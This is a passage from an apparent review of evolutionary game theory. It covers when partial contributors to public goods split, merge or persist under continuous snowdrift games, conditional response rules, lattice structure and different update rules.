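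At the end of the split, 62 per cent of players give everything, the others give nothing, and both groups earn 8.63. A player who gives 0.54 would earn only 8.54, so that strategy can't spread. Partial cooperators could invade this mixture of full cooperators and defectors if costs were linear, but not with these falling costs.

The high contributors need not give the maximum. Hauert (2004), in *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, an online tutorial to the original work, gives an example with a saturating benefit and a cost that rises logarithmically. The population splits, but the high contributors stop at about 2.1 because giving more would not increase their payoff. These partial cooperators coexist with players who give very little. A population that starts very close to zero instead falls to zero and never reaches the branching point.

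Groups in nature vary in size, which can prevent a split. *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* (2010) finds that when payoffs are benefits minus costs, as they are here, fluctuations in group size make branching less likely. Large enough fluctuations always turn a branching point into a contribution level that resists nearby mutants. When benefits and costs are multiplied together, fluctuations can either prevent a split or cause one.

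### The tragedy of the commune

Doebeli and Hauert call the split the "tragedy of the commune", a play on the tragedy of the commons, in which contributions help only others and therefore disappear. In the commune, everyone contributes to a common good and benefits from their own contribution, but selection still produces a few large contributors and many small ones, or the reverse.

The payoffs in the first two rows of the table show why the name fits:

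| | Splitting example (c₂ = −1.6) | Stable example (c₂ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 0.6: payoff of each player | 3.02 | 3.84 |
| Full cooperators beside defectors: share of full cooperators | 59 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Full cooperators beside defectors: average payoff | 2.69 | 3.48 |
| Where small mutations lead | to the mixture | to 0.6 |

In the splitting example, average payoffs fall by 11 per cent, although the average contribution barely changes and every mutant who moved away from 0.6 gained at first. The mixture is wasteful in the same way as the mixtures under linear costs, and the falling cost of each further unit doesn't make up for this. Both uniform populations would do best if everyone gave more than 0.9, so players choosing together would pick neither the middle level nor the mixture.

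Doebeli and Hauert suggest that a split among people could lead to conflicts over fairness. When a full cooperator meets a defector in the splitting example, the cooperator earns 1.64 and the defector 4.60. Over many meetings with random partners, however, both types average 2.69, because a defector often meets another defector and gets nothing. The unfairness is in individual encounters and in who contributes.

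They also suggest a more favourable reading, in which the split is a first step towards division of labour and perhaps multicellular life. A single snowdrift game is a weak model of this, because the low contributors do no other useful work. Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021) studied populations that play several snowdrift games at once and can split in more than one direction, some of which promote division of labour. As the population nears the branching point, variation builds up at right angles to the direction in which selection has been pushing it, which makes the direction of the split predictable.

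### High and low contributors can merge again

A population divided into high and low contributors might also become uniform. In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki and Okada (2015) start with the usual result of the all-or-nothing snowdrift game, a stable mixture of full cooperators and defectors, and then let contributions change in small steps.

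With quadratic curves, the parabola opens downward if b₂ < c₂, and players in each group then gain by moving their contributions towards the other group's. The full cooperators give less and less, the defectors give more and more, and both approach the middle level x*. One group may die out on the way, but the survivors still continue to x*. Sasaki and Okada call this evolutionary merging.

Their conditions for the snowdrift game, where b₂ is always negative, are therefore:

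- If 2b₂ < c₂ < b₂, a uniform population splits, and a mixture of full cooperators and defectors lasts.
- If b₂ < c₂, a mixture merges into one middle level, and a uniform population at that level stays there.

Every cost curve that is straight or bends upward belongs to the merging case. In the stable example above, a population that started as a mix of full cooperators and defectors would merge at a contribution of 0.6. The average contribution would fall from 0.63 to 0.6, but the average payoff would rise from 3.48 to 3.84.

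Sasaki and Okada conclude that the continuous game is more likely to merge cooperators and defectors than to split them, in the sense that merging occurs over a wider range of parameters. How often merging happens in nature depends on how real costs behave, which their analysis can't determine. A large fixed cost that an organism incurs before it can contribute anything favours splitting, while costs that arise because it tires or runs short of resources as it contributes more favour merging.

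Sasaki and Okada also point out that a change in the environment could move a population from one outcome to the other. In the splitting example, a lone full cooperator among defectors earns 1.64. If this payoff rises above 2.04 while costs and the defectors' advantage among full cooperators stay the same, b₂ becomes smaller than c₂ and the two groups merge. They compare this with whitefish in large European lakes, where nutrient pollution caused separate species to merge. This is only an analogy, because those fish were not known to be playing a snowdrift game.

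### Why probabilities don't split

All of these results treat a contribution level as a fixed share of the full amount. If s is instead the probability of giving everything, selection can't cause a split in a well-mixed population, even if the returns are curved. A player's average payoff is then

s × (average payoff from giving everything) + (1 − s) × (average payoff from giving nothing)

This is linear in s for any benefit curve. At a middle level where full and zero contribution have equal payoffs, the line is flat, so every mutant earns the same as the residents. Sasaki and Okada make this point about the two-player game. Rare mutants can spread by chance, but selection causes neither divergence nor convergence.

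In the splitting example, a population in which every player gives everything with probability 0.59 earns 2.69 per player, the same as the divided population. The two populations also look the same on any one occasion, since 59 per cent of players give everything in each. An observer could tell them apart only by watching the same players repeatedly.

*Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) studies players who cooperate with some probability in finite populations with nonlinear returns. They found that cooperation fails when a group is about as large as the whole population, whatever the shape of the returns. When the whole population forms a single group, those who contribute less always earn more than those who contribute more.

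A population can also divide without selection favouring division. In *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015) gave players in a linear public goods game the option to stay out for a small fixed payoff. Each player had a contribution level and a probability of joining. With five invited players, r = 3 and a payoff of 1 for staying out, the population circled around a contribution of 0.5 and a joining probability of 0.54, the point at which every possible behaviour earns the same payoff.

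Once the population came close to this point, the players' strategies spread out by chance. In one run the players formed two groups, one contributing near 0 and joining often, the other contributing near 1 and joining rarely. This lasted for more than 30,000 steps, until one group disappeared by chance and the population quickly became uniform again. This kind of split is much more fragile than one in the snowdrift game, where selection restores either group when it becomes rare.

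### Neighbours make splits both rarer and more common

The populations discussed so far have all been well mixed. In *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, Hauert and Doebeli (2021) examine what happens when individuals interact with their neighbours. Their calculation for very small mutations predicts fewer splits than in a well-mixed population, but in their simulations, interacting with neighbours tended to make populations more diverse, especially under strong selection. Luo and colleagues report only the first result when they summarise the research on neighbours as showing that such interactions suppress evolutionary branching.

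Hauert (2021) lists the settings of these simulations in an interactive companion to the paper. Most used a 100 × 100 lattice with four neighbours per player. The strength of selection, w, ranged from 1 (weak) to 100 (strong).

The clearest example is the linear continuous prisoner's dilemma, in which players benefit only from their neighbours' contributions. The calculation predicts full contribution if a unit costs less than a quarter of the benefit it brings, and no contribution if it costs more. At a cost of 0.3, contributions fell to zero as predicted under moderate selection (w = 10), but high and low contributors coexisted under stronger selection (w = 100).

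Under strong selection, mutants who give slightly more than their neighbours lose, but mutants who give much more can invade. The range of larger contributions that can't spread narrows as selection gets stronger, so a single large mutation or a lucky series of small ones can cross it. A uniform population on a lattice can therefore end up with high and low contributors coexisting, even with linear returns.

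Interactions between neighbours can also cause a split despite linear costs, which would otherwise prevent one. Hauert and Doebeli simulated a saturating benefit with linear costs, for which the calculation gives a middle level of 1.05. Under weak selection, the population stayed at this level. Under strong selection, mutants who gave more could invade, but those who gave less could not. The simulated population split already at w = 10.

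The calculation predicts that a lattice changes the conditions for a split in the snowdrift game. With b₂ = −0.25, c₁ = 2, b₁ = 1.65 and c₂ = −0.5, each further unit costs its giver 0.35 more than it returns at every uniform level in a well-mixed population, so contributions there fall to zero. On the lattice, they split into high and low. Across the range that Hauert and Doebeli examined, the calculation predicts lattice splits only where contributions would disappear in a well-mixed population. The predicted region for splits is markedly smaller on the lattice than in a well-mixed population, and simulations with weak or moderate selection agree well with this prediction. In simulations with strong selection (w = 100), splits occurred over a much larger region.

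They then tested whether the extra splits depend on mutation size. For four sets of parameter values that had produced a split under strong selection, they reduced the typical mutation size from 0.01 to 0.0001. In three cases, the population then evolved as the calculation predicts, without splitting. In the fourth, with b₁ = 1.9 and c₂ = −0.3, it still split, though much more slowly, even with mutations as small as 0.000001 and stronger selection.

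## The case that partial contributors last by responding to others

In the models so far, a player's contribution does not depend on what the rest of the group gives. People who play repeatedly in the same group can see what others give and adjust. Their strategy is then a rule that links their own contribution to the others' average, so they may contribute partially without having a fixed level.

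Otsubo, Kido and Mori study one such rule, the hump-shaped response. If the other members give x on average, a hump-shaped player gives

x when x is 0.5 or less, and 1 − x when x is above 0.5

This player gives 0.3 when the others average either 0.3 or 0.7, and nothing when everyone else gives everything. Some people behave this way in laboratory experiments. Players who follow this rule exploit generous groups, but in Otsubo and colleagues' simulations they can coexist with full cooperators and keep defectors rare.

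### Four rules in a repeated game

Hump-shaped players compete with full cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators, who give exactly what the others gave on average.

Each player starts with a belief about the others' average contribution and acts on it. In every later round, the player responds to the average of the round before. The rounds continue until contributions stop changing, and only these final contributions determine the payoff:

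payoff = 1 + 0.4 × n × S(average contribution of the group) − own contribution

The 1 is the player's starting money, and n is the group size. S is an S-shaped benefit function that rises from 0 to 1, with its midpoint at an average contribution of 0.5. At a steepness of 1 it is almost a straight line, and at 128 it is almost a step. If S were a straight line, each unit contributed would return 0.4 to its giver whatever the group size, so the multiplication factor r is 0.4n. Larger groups therefore gain more from full cooperation, which earns each member 1.6 in a group of 4 and 6.4 in a group of 16.

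Otsubo and colleagues simulated 250 groups over 50,000 generations, with 20 runs for each combination of group size (3 to 16 players) and steepness. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited their parent's rule and, with slight variation, its starting belief. In each generation, one player in a hundred switched to a random rule, and the next generation formed new groups at random. Every run began with defectors who expected each other to contribute nothing.

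### Small, medium and large groups

At a steepness of 16, the outcome depended on group size. In groups of 4, about 96 per cent of players were conditional cooperators. In groups of 12, hump-shaped players made up about 56 per cent and full cooperators 23 per cent, and the average contribution was close to 0.56. In groups of 16, defectors were the most common type and the average contribution fell to about 0.05.

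When Otsubo and colleagues left out the hump-shaped rule, defectors prevailed in groups of 9 or more. Hump-shaped players therefore maintained cooperation in groups too large for conditional cooperators to do so.

Conditional cooperators do well in small groups because anyone who gives less lowers everyone's earnings, including their own. Suppose a hump-shaped player joins three conditional cooperators who all expect full contributions. By the rules above, the four settle at 0.42 and earn 0.92 each, compared with 1.6 if all had contributed fully. A defector brings the others' contributions down to zero. Larger groups are more likely to contain a defector. If 5 per cent of players are defectors, 81 per cent of groups of 4 have none, compared with 54 per cent of groups of 12. Larger groups therefore make it harder for conditional cooperators to take hold in a population that starts with only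 defectors.

### One full cooperator tips the group

The coexistence of hump-shaped players and full cooperators is easiest to understand when the benefit function is a true step, where a group gets the full benefit if its average contribution is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise.

A group made up only of hump-shaped players can't get past the step. Whatever they expect at first, their contributions end up at or below 0.5. If they all expect 0.4, they all give 0.4. If they all expect 0.8, they give 0.2 in the first round and then match each other at 0.2.

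Now replace one of them with a full cooperator. The others match a slightly higher average each round and so give more each round, until the average they see passes 0.5. From then on they cut back when the average rises and give more when it falls. Otsubo and colleagues show that h hump-shaped players in a group of n, with full cooperators in the remaining places, settle at

contribution of each hump-shaped player = (h − 1) / (n − 2 + h)

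With even one full cooperator, the group's average always ends up above 0.5. For groups of 12, the formula gives these payoffs:

| Full cooperators in the group | Each hump-shaped player gives | Group average | Payoff of a hump-shaped player | Payoff of a full cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 (if all expect 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 5.32 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 5.35 | 4.80 |
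| 4 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 5.41 | 4.80 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.92 | 5.80 | 4.80 |

Hump-shaped players always earn more than full cooperators in the same group. But in a group with no full cooperators, switching to full cooperation would raise a hump-shaped player's payoff from 0.60 to 4.80. In a group that already has a full cooperator, the same switch would lower it from 5.32 to 4.80. Full cooperators therefore spread when they are rare and decline when they are common, so neither type can displace the other.

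Otsubo and colleagues find that this mixture exists whenever 0.4n is above 0.75, which holds for every group size they studied. In groups of 12, their formula gives a balance of about 17 per cent full cooperators if starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About one group in ten then has no full cooperator and gets nothing.

Full cooperators in the mixture earn 4.80, as much as they would if everyone gave everything, because their groups always pass the step. Hump-shaped players earn the same on average, even though the population contributes only about 0.52 per player. A softer threshold makes the mixture less productive. At a steepness of 16, a group that contributes 0.56 per player on average earns 3.9 per player, well below 4.8.

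The softer threshold also weakens the incentive to be the full cooperator. In a group of 12 at a steepness of 16, one full cooperator among hump-shaped players yields only 58 per cent of the full benefit. A player gains by becoming that cooperator only if the group would otherwise settle below about 0.493. This fits Otsubo and colleagues' finding that hump-shaped players do best when the benefit function is close to a step.

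### Why a lone cooperator among defectors changes nothing

A full cooperator among eleven defectors raises the group's average from 0 to 0.08, which is still far from the threshold. The cooperator earns 0 while the defectors earn 1. The cooperator would make a difference only if about half of the others already cooperated.

Full cooperators and defectors can still coexist, but Otsubo and colleagues find that this requires groups of at least 11. This minimum depends on the chance that one player's contribution is decisive. In a group of 10, this chance is at most 24.6 per cent and a decisive contribution brings a benefit of 4, so the expected gain is at most 0.98, just less than the cost of 1. In a group of 11, the highest chance is the same but the benefit is 4.4, so the expected gain can reach 1.08.

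Even then, a population of defectors remains stable. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, give the example of a three-player game where two must cooperate. If the cost of cooperating rises until the cooperators disappear, lowering it again does not bring them back.

Hump-shaped players can get a group out of this trap. In a group with at least one defector and no full cooperator, they match each other's contributions down to zero and earn the same as the defectors. Because the rule doesn't lower their payoff there, they can become common by chance, and once they are common a full cooperator gains by joining them. A single volunteer can then meet a threshold that otherwise requires half the group's full contributions. In an ordinary game where one volunteer is enough, 13 per cent of players would volunteer for the same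 benefit in groups of 12. The share is somewhat higher here because hump-shaped players give almost half of a full contribution themselves, so a volunteer gives only about half a contribution more than they do.

### Why the other two rules can't invade

When a group contains both full cooperators and defectors, the hump-shaped players follow whichever type is more numerous. The response rule implies that while they match the others, their contributions approach

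full cooperators / (full cooperators + defectors)

The group passes the threshold of 0.5 if full cooperators outnumber defectors and fails if defectors outnumber full cooperators. If the numbers are equal, the group ends up at exactly 0.5, where the S-shaped function gives half the benefit.

A defector who replaces a hump-shaped player in a group of 12 therefore halves the benefit if the group has exactly one full cooperator, and earns 3.4 instead of 5.32. With two or more full cooperators, the defector earns 5.8, only about 0.4 more than a hump-shaped player would. With none, the defector also gains less than 0.5. In the mixture calculated above, 28 per cent of defectors would land in a group with one full cooperator. This lowers defectors' average payoff to about 4.5, slightly below the 4.8 that the others earn, so defectors can't spread.

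Conditional cooperators lose to hump-shaped players by even less, only about 2 per cent of their payoff averaged over groups. They can't do better than hump-shaped players in the same group because they never give less and receive the same benefit. In a group with one full cooperator and ten hump-shaped players, for example, a conditional cooperator's contribution settles at 0.52 and each hump-shaped player's at 0.47. Selection removes conditional cooperators slowly while mutation keeps producing more, which probably explains why about a fifth of the players in Otsubo and colleagues' groups of 12 were still conditional cooperators or defectors.

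### Cautious cooperators on a lattice

The opposite response, holding back when others give too little, can also protect cooperation. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, simulated the linear public goods game on a square lattice with defectors and five types of cooperator. Each player belonged to five groups of five. The types, C0 to C4, contributed 1 to a group only if at least 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the other members, respectively, were also willing to cooperate. C0 players are ordinary full cooperators, while the others often contribute partially because they give to only some of their five groups.

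At a noise of κ = 0.5, ordinary cooperators died out when r was 3.748 or lower. When Szolnoki and Perc added one conditional type, defectors gave way at a lower r, and the more cautious the type, the lower the r. When C4 players started with a third of the lattice, defectors could not survive even as r approached 1, where cooperation produces almost no gain.

At a straight border, a C4 player beside a defector contributes to only one of its five groups, the one centred on the neighbour farther from the border, because the other four contain a defector. At r = 1.05, this player earns 0.05, while the defector earns nothing because no C4 player contributes to a group that includes a defector. The C4 players at the border therefore give very little and shield the more generous players behind them. Szolnoki and Perc saw the defectors shrink into isolated "bubbles" and disappear.

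With all five types of cooperator present at low r, defectors first eliminated C0 to C3, and the C4 players then eliminated the defectors. At r = 4.5, the defectors died out and all five types survived. In both cases, everyone ended up contributing fully to every group. Players contributed partially only while defectors remained, whereas the hump-shaped players in Otsubo and colleagues' model keep contributing partially.

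This protection requires unusually good information, because a C4 player counts a neighbour as willing even if that neighbour currently gives nothing. If C4 players could only see past contributions, they would all wait for each other and none would start contributing.

Szolnoki and Perc expect the mechanism to work on any network where players keep the same neighbours for a long time. They argue that it fails in a well-mixed population, because C4 players almost always meet a defector and so never contribute. But under their payoff formula, C4 players can earn more than defectors even in a well-mixed population. If the population contains only these two types, defectors always earn nothing, while C4 players earn r − 1 in any group without a defector. If half the population are C4 players and r = 3, their average advantage is 0.125 per group. The advantage nearly vanishes when C4 players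 are rare or r is close to 1, and defectors do better if there are also less cautious cooperators to exploit.

### More rules to choose from

Otsubo and colleagues' mixture depends on limiting players to four rules, none of which is to give a fixed part of the full amount. A calculation with the same response rule suggests that this omission matters. If a player who always gives 0.6 joins eleven hump-shaped players, the eleven settle at 0.495 each, the group averages 0.504, and with a sharp threshold everyone gets the full benefit. The player who gives 0.6 earns 5.2, whereas a full cooperator would earn 4.8. Any fixed contribution slightly above 0.5 would also get the group over the threshold, and the player would give less. Full cooperators might then disappear, leaving two kinds of partial contributor. Otsubo and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need testing with continuous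 strategies.

Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, did offer players a wider choice. Each rule set a contribution of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of three cases, in which the others contributed 0, 0.5 or 1 on average, and interpolated linearly between them. This gives 27 rules, including the hump-shaped one. Returns were linear, and the population was 20 groups of 20. Some groups came into conflict, and the group with the higher average contribution was more likely to win and replace the other.

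Contributions fell below 0.1 in the first 20 generations and then rose to about 0.8. By then, about 90 per cent of players followed the same rule. They gave nothing until the others averaged more than half, then gave more as that average rose, up to the full amount when everyone else did. Only four rules, not including the hump-shaped one, kept more than a negligible share.

This result doesn't contradict Otsubo and colleagues' findings, because with linear returns there is no threshold that a full cooperator could push the group past. Groups of hump-shaped players also can't average more than 0.5 on their own, so they would lose conflicts with more generous groups. Otsubo and colleagues note that similar strategies destabilise cooperation between pairs of players when returns are linear. Partial contributors of this kind therefore seem to need both a threshold and groups of more than two.

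### Settling down and the turning point

Both models assume that contributions have settled before payoffs count. In Zhang and Perc's model, players who follow the winning rule settle on high contributions only because everyone starts out expecting full contributions. If these players expected 0.95 instead, they would give 0.9 in the first round, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and finally nothing.

Hump-shaped players recover slowly from low expectations. If eleven of them expect nothing and play with one full cooperator, the average they see passes 0.5 only after eight rounds. The full cooperator contributes fully throughout, and Otsubo and colleagues' payoffs exclude these rounds. In a short game, being the player who tips the group would be less attractive.

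*Evolutionary Dynamics of Coordinated Cooperation* (2018) models players who negotiate their intentions before they play a game. Full cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators can coexist in that model.

Whether the mixture survives also depends on the turning point of the hump, which Otsubo and colleagues fix at 0.5, the midpoint of the benefit function. If players start to cut back before the group reaches the threshold, the hump-shaped rule is no longer advantageous and can undermine cooperation. With a sharp threshold at 0.6 and a turning point still at 0.5, for example, a group of 12 would need five full cooperators instead of one. The mixture survives if the turning point is at or above the threshold.

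Selection might adjust the turning point if it could vary between players. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game*, let players with different levels of tolerance compete. These players contribute when their group has few enough defectors and otherwise stay out for a small fixed payoff. Checking the number of defectors reduces their payoff. In a well-mixed population, only one tolerance level survived at a time, and this level rose with r. On a lattice, two levels could coexist.

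Players can also learn a hump-shaped response rather than inherit it. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) reports that players who learn by reinforcement, favouring actions that have been rewarded before, come to defect when their neighbourhood is highly cooperative. Otsubo and colleagues say it is an open question whether people who respond this way adjust their turning point to the threshold they face.

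## How payoffs for the middle option and the rule for switching change the result

Much of the disagreement over partial contributors comes from two modelling choices, either of which can reverse a result. These are what the middle option earns against each kind of partner and how players change their behaviour.

### A middle option with its own payoffs

The half cooperators that Huang and Han study need no separate row in the payoff table. Chen, Pan and He instead proposed a separate strategy in 2022, the quasi-cooperator, and found that it weakens defectors in a very large well-mixed population. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), in *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma*, tested the same strategy on a lattice. The payoffs are:

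| Payoff to a… | against a full cooperator | against a quasi-cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| full cooperator | 1 | 1 − α | −δ |
| quasi-cooperator | 1 + α | ρ | m − δ |
| defector | b | b − λ | 0 |

The temptation to defect is b, and a full cooperator loses δ to a defector. A quasi-cooperator gets α from a full cooperator. It loses m less to a defector than a full cooperator does, and the defector gains λ less from it than from a full cooperator. Two quasi-cooperators earn ρ each. Lee and colleagues kept ρ at 0.5 and δ at 0.1 and varied b, α, m and λ. In many of their runs, α was 0.1, m was 0.2 and λ was 0.7.

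With those values and b = 1.2, a quasi-cooperator can be compared with a player who gives exactly half:

| Payoff to a… | Quasi-cooperator model | True half cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| full cooperator who meets the middle player | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| middle player who meets a full cooperator | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| middle player who meets another | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| middle player who meets a defector | 0.1 | −0.05 |
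| defector who meets the middle player | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The biggest difference is in the first row. A full cooperator earns 0.45 with a half cooperator, which gives it only half a contribution, and 0.9 with a quasi-cooperator, almost as much as with another full cooperator. The quasi-cooperator's restraint does not reduce the pair's total payoff, which is always 2, the same as for two full cooperators.

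No choice of α makes a quasi-cooperator match a player who gives a fixed share when b is between 1 and 2, the range Lee and colleagues studied. To match a half cooperator at b = 1.2, for example, α would have to be 0.55 in the full cooperator's payoff and 0.1 in the quasi-cooperator's. The two values agree only when b = 2 + δ, whatever fixed share the player gives.

This difference in payoffs determines whether full cooperators can spread when they are rare. Among quasi-cooperators, a full cooperator earns 0.9 while the others earn 0.5 from each other, so full cooperators spread. Among half cooperators, a full cooperator earns 0.45 while the others earn 0.525, so full cooperators die out. Without defectors, a well-mixed population of full cooperators and quasi-cooperators would settle at 80 per cent full cooperators and 20 per cent quasi-cooperators, while half cooperators would replace full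 cooperators completely.

The fourth row matters as much. Defectors earn 0 in a population of defectors, so a quasi-cooperator who earns 0.1 there can spread. A player who gives a fixed share s earns −sδ there, which is never above 0. With all three strategies present at b = 1.2, the table gives a stable mix of 36 per cent full cooperators, 27 per cent quasi-cooperators and 36 per cent defectors, each earning 0.57. Full cooperators survive in this well-mixed population because of the payoffs in the middle row and column, so their survival is not evidence that giving half protects cooperation.

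### Why a lattice can be worse for quasi-cooperators

Lee and colleagues placed between 40,000 and 160,000 players on a square lattice, with the usual imitation rule and a noise of 0.5. As the temptation b rose, defectors did better on the lattice than in a well-mixed population, and neither full cooperators nor quasi-cooperators survived. This is surprising because clustering often helps cooperators, so one would expect quasi-cooperators to do even better among fixed neighbours.

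Lee and colleagues trace this to the game between quasi-cooperators and defectors. If m > δ and b − λ > ρ, the best reply to a defector is to quasi-cooperate, and the best reply to a quasi-cooperator is to defect. This is a snowdrift game with two levels of effort. When λ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, b must exceed 1.2 for it to arise. The results at exactly b = 1.2 fit this boundary. Varying α there made no significant difference between the lattice and the well-mixed population, and the lattice was slightly better for quasi-cooperators.

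Above the boundary, at b = 1.8, when a defector meets a quasi-cooperator, the defector earns 1.1 and the quasi-cooperator earns 0.1. In a well-mixed population, the two strategies balance at about 14 per cent quasi-cooperators, because rare quasi-cooperators mostly compare their payoffs with those of defectors who met only other defectors and earned nothing.

On a lattice, a rare quasi-cooperator compares itself with the defectors who exploit it. It earns 0.4 when surrounded by four defectors, while each of them earns 1.1, and it copies a defector in 80 per cent of these comparisons. A block of quasi-cooperators expands where its edge is straight, because a quasi-cooperator there earns 1.6 and the defector outside earns 1.1. Where the edge is ragged and both touch two players of each kind, the quasi-cooperator earns 1.2 and the defector 2.2. Blocks also gain little from holding together,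 because two quasi-cooperators earn a total of 1, less than the 1.2 that a quasi-cooperator and a defector earn together.

To check how general the result is, Lee and colleagues tested 14,641 combinations of b, α, λ and m, using eleven values of each. Defectors took over in a much larger part of this range on the lattice than in the well-mixed population. The gap was widest when λ was low, which makes exploiting a quasi-cooperator profitable. Only when λ and m were both large did the lattice have the advantage, with quasi-cooperators taking over completely for more combinations than in the well-mixed population. Defection is a poor choice under those conditions because a defector gains little from a quasi-cooperator, and a quasi-cooperator does well against a defector.

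### Players who try a strategy for themselves

Imitators can adopt only a strategy that a neighbour already uses, so a player surrounded by defectors can't switch to quasi-cooperation even when it would give a higher payoff. Lee and colleagues therefore also simulated myopic best response. Under this rule, a player picks one of the two strategies it is not using, calculates the payoff it would get if its neighbours kept their strategies, and switches with a probability that rises with the gain.

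At b = 1.8, a defector among four defectors earns 0 and would earn 0.4 as a quasi-cooperator, so it switches 69 per cent of the time when it considers this. A defector next to two quasi-cooperators earns 2.2 and would earn 1.2 by switching, so it switches only 12 per cent of the time. Players therefore tend to do the opposite of their neighbours, which suits a snowdrift game. Under this rule, full cooperators and quasi-cooperators survived on the lattice across the whole range of b. All three strategies were present at every combination of parameters, so Lee and colleagues left this rule out of their map of outcomes.

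Players who best respond with noise sometimes choose a worse strategy, so no strategy ever disappears under this rule. The survival of all three strategies therefore doesn't show that quasi-cooperators sustain cooperation. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.2 and δ = 0.1, without quasi-cooperators, a player with four neighbours earns between 0.4 and 0.8 more by defecting than by cooperating. At a noise of 0.5, between 17 and 31 per cent of players still cooperate at any time. Some of the cooperation in Lee and colleagues' best-response runs must come from this noise, and only a comparison with the two-strategy game at the same noise would separate it from the effect of quasi-cooperators.

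In a game with diminishing returns, the best-response rule can change which contribution levels coexist, even without noise. In the earlier five-player example with saturating benefits, each player in a well-mixed population ends up contributing 0.46, for a group total of 2.3. Suppose instead that five fixed partners start by contributing nothing and then choose their best contributions in turn. The first two give the maximum of 1, the third gives 0.3, and the last two give nothing because the total is already 2.3. Nobody gains by changing, so two full cooperators, one partial cooperator and two defectors continue to coexist. This arrangement would not last under imitation, because the defectors earn 9 and the full cooperators earn 8, so players would copy defection.

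### Giving half or tossing a coin

With linear payoffs, a player who always gives half earns the same on average as one who gives everything or nothing with equal probability, but the two strategies can still lead to different results on a network. In *Spatial reciprocity for discrete, continuous and mixed strategy setups*, Kokubo, Wang and Tanimoto (2015) compared all-or-nothing strategies, fixed partial contributions and probabilities of contributing, and found that the outcomes differed considerably. The pattern also differed between the weak prisoner's dilemma and the stag-hunt boundary game.

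Tanimoto (2017), in *Coevolution of discrete, mixed, and continuous strategy systems*, let the three types compete in one population, so players could switch both their level of cooperation and how they carried it out. Players who cooperated with some probability took over the whole population in most of the range where a dilemma exists, and payoffs rose. Tanimoto argues that this happens because fairly cooperative players of this type can defect against defecting neighbours and so avoid exploitation.

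But a player who defects at random also defects against cooperators, and on average loses as much to a defector as one who gives a fixed share. The advantage must therefore come from how individual rounds turn out and who copies whom afterwards. Luck in a single round can outweigh the cost of cooperating. For example, if a player in a two-player public goods game has eight neighbours who each cooperate with probability 0.9, cooperating costs 0.05 per partner, and a partner's cooperation is worth 1.05, then chance typically moves the player's total payoff by about 0.9 in either direction, while cooperating with all eight neighbours costs only 0.4.

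Si and colleagues measured how this luck affects the results by running each setting 100 times at κ = 0.1. Outcomes varied most between runs when players cooperated with some probability, less when they contributed a fixed share, and least when they contributed all or nothing. In small populations on a lattice with eight neighbours, players who used probabilities also cooperated least on average. On lattices with four neighbours, their cooperation ended at a dilemma strength of 0.02, lower than for either of the other types.

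Three of their runs with probabilities show how the same settings can lead to different results. All had a dilemma strength of 0.05 and 10,000 players, and in all three cooperation first collapsed to a few small clusters. The players in these clusters happened to cooperate with probability 0.86 in the first run, 0.92 in the second and 0.99 in the third. Cooperation then died out in the first run, settled at 26 per cent in the second and reached 55 per cent in the third.

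Chance mattered less on larger lattices, where the results with probabilities also moved closer to those of the other two types. A larger lattice probably contains enough surviving clusters that at least one cooperates almost always and can spread. Si and colleagues found the same convergence in well-mixed populations, where the three types were almost indistinguishable at 10,000 players. However, selection eliminates cooperation in large well-mixed populations whatever the type.

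Si and colleagues also argue that the differences depend on clustering, meaning how often two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. When they randomly rewired the links on their lattices, which reduces clustering but keeps the average number of neighbours the same, the variation between runs vanished. This result is partly trivial, because at the dilemma strength they used, 0.05, cooperation fell to zero as clustering disappeared, so the runs could no longer differ in their level of cooperation.

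Fixed shares and probabilities should therefore give similar results in large populations with linear payoffs, though not necessarily with curved ones.

### Who competes for an empty place

When players reproduce instead of copying each other, the order of birth and death can decide whether cooperation survives. Under death-birth updating, which Luo and colleagues use, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place. Under birth-death updating, a player from anywhere in the population reproduces, with more successful players more likely to do so, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. The order hardly matters in a well-mixed population.

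The switching rule matters a great deal on a network. Suppose each player has four neighbours, and a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff per neighbour to give that neighbour 5. Because offspring settle next to their parents, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other three neighbours than a defector has.

After a player dies, a cooperator and a defector on either side of the empty place compete for it. Both had the dead player as a neighbour, so they received the same from it. The cooperator received 5 more than the defector from its other neighbours and lost 4 through its own contributions, so its payoff is 1 higher and it is more likely to win the place.

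Under birth-death updating, the result depends on how a cooperator's payoff compares with that of a neighbouring defector, because each can replace the other. The cooperator again receives 5 more from its other neighbours, but the defector receives 5 from this cooperator, which cancels the advantage. The cooperator's cost of 4 therefore leaves it 4 behind, however large the benefit.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, interpret the cancellation as competition between relatives that offsets the help relatives give each other. They also point out that natural populations don't follow a strict order of births and deaths, so they mix the two rules at random. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, the effect of a mixture is the average of the two rules' effects, weighted by how often each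 rule applies. In the example, cooperation then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio equal to the number of neighbours divided by the share of death-birth steps.

| Rule, for players with four neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperation spreads |
|---|---|
| all steps death-birth | 4 |
| half of the steps death-birth | 8 |
| one step in ten death-birth | 40 |
| all steps birth-death | none is high enough |

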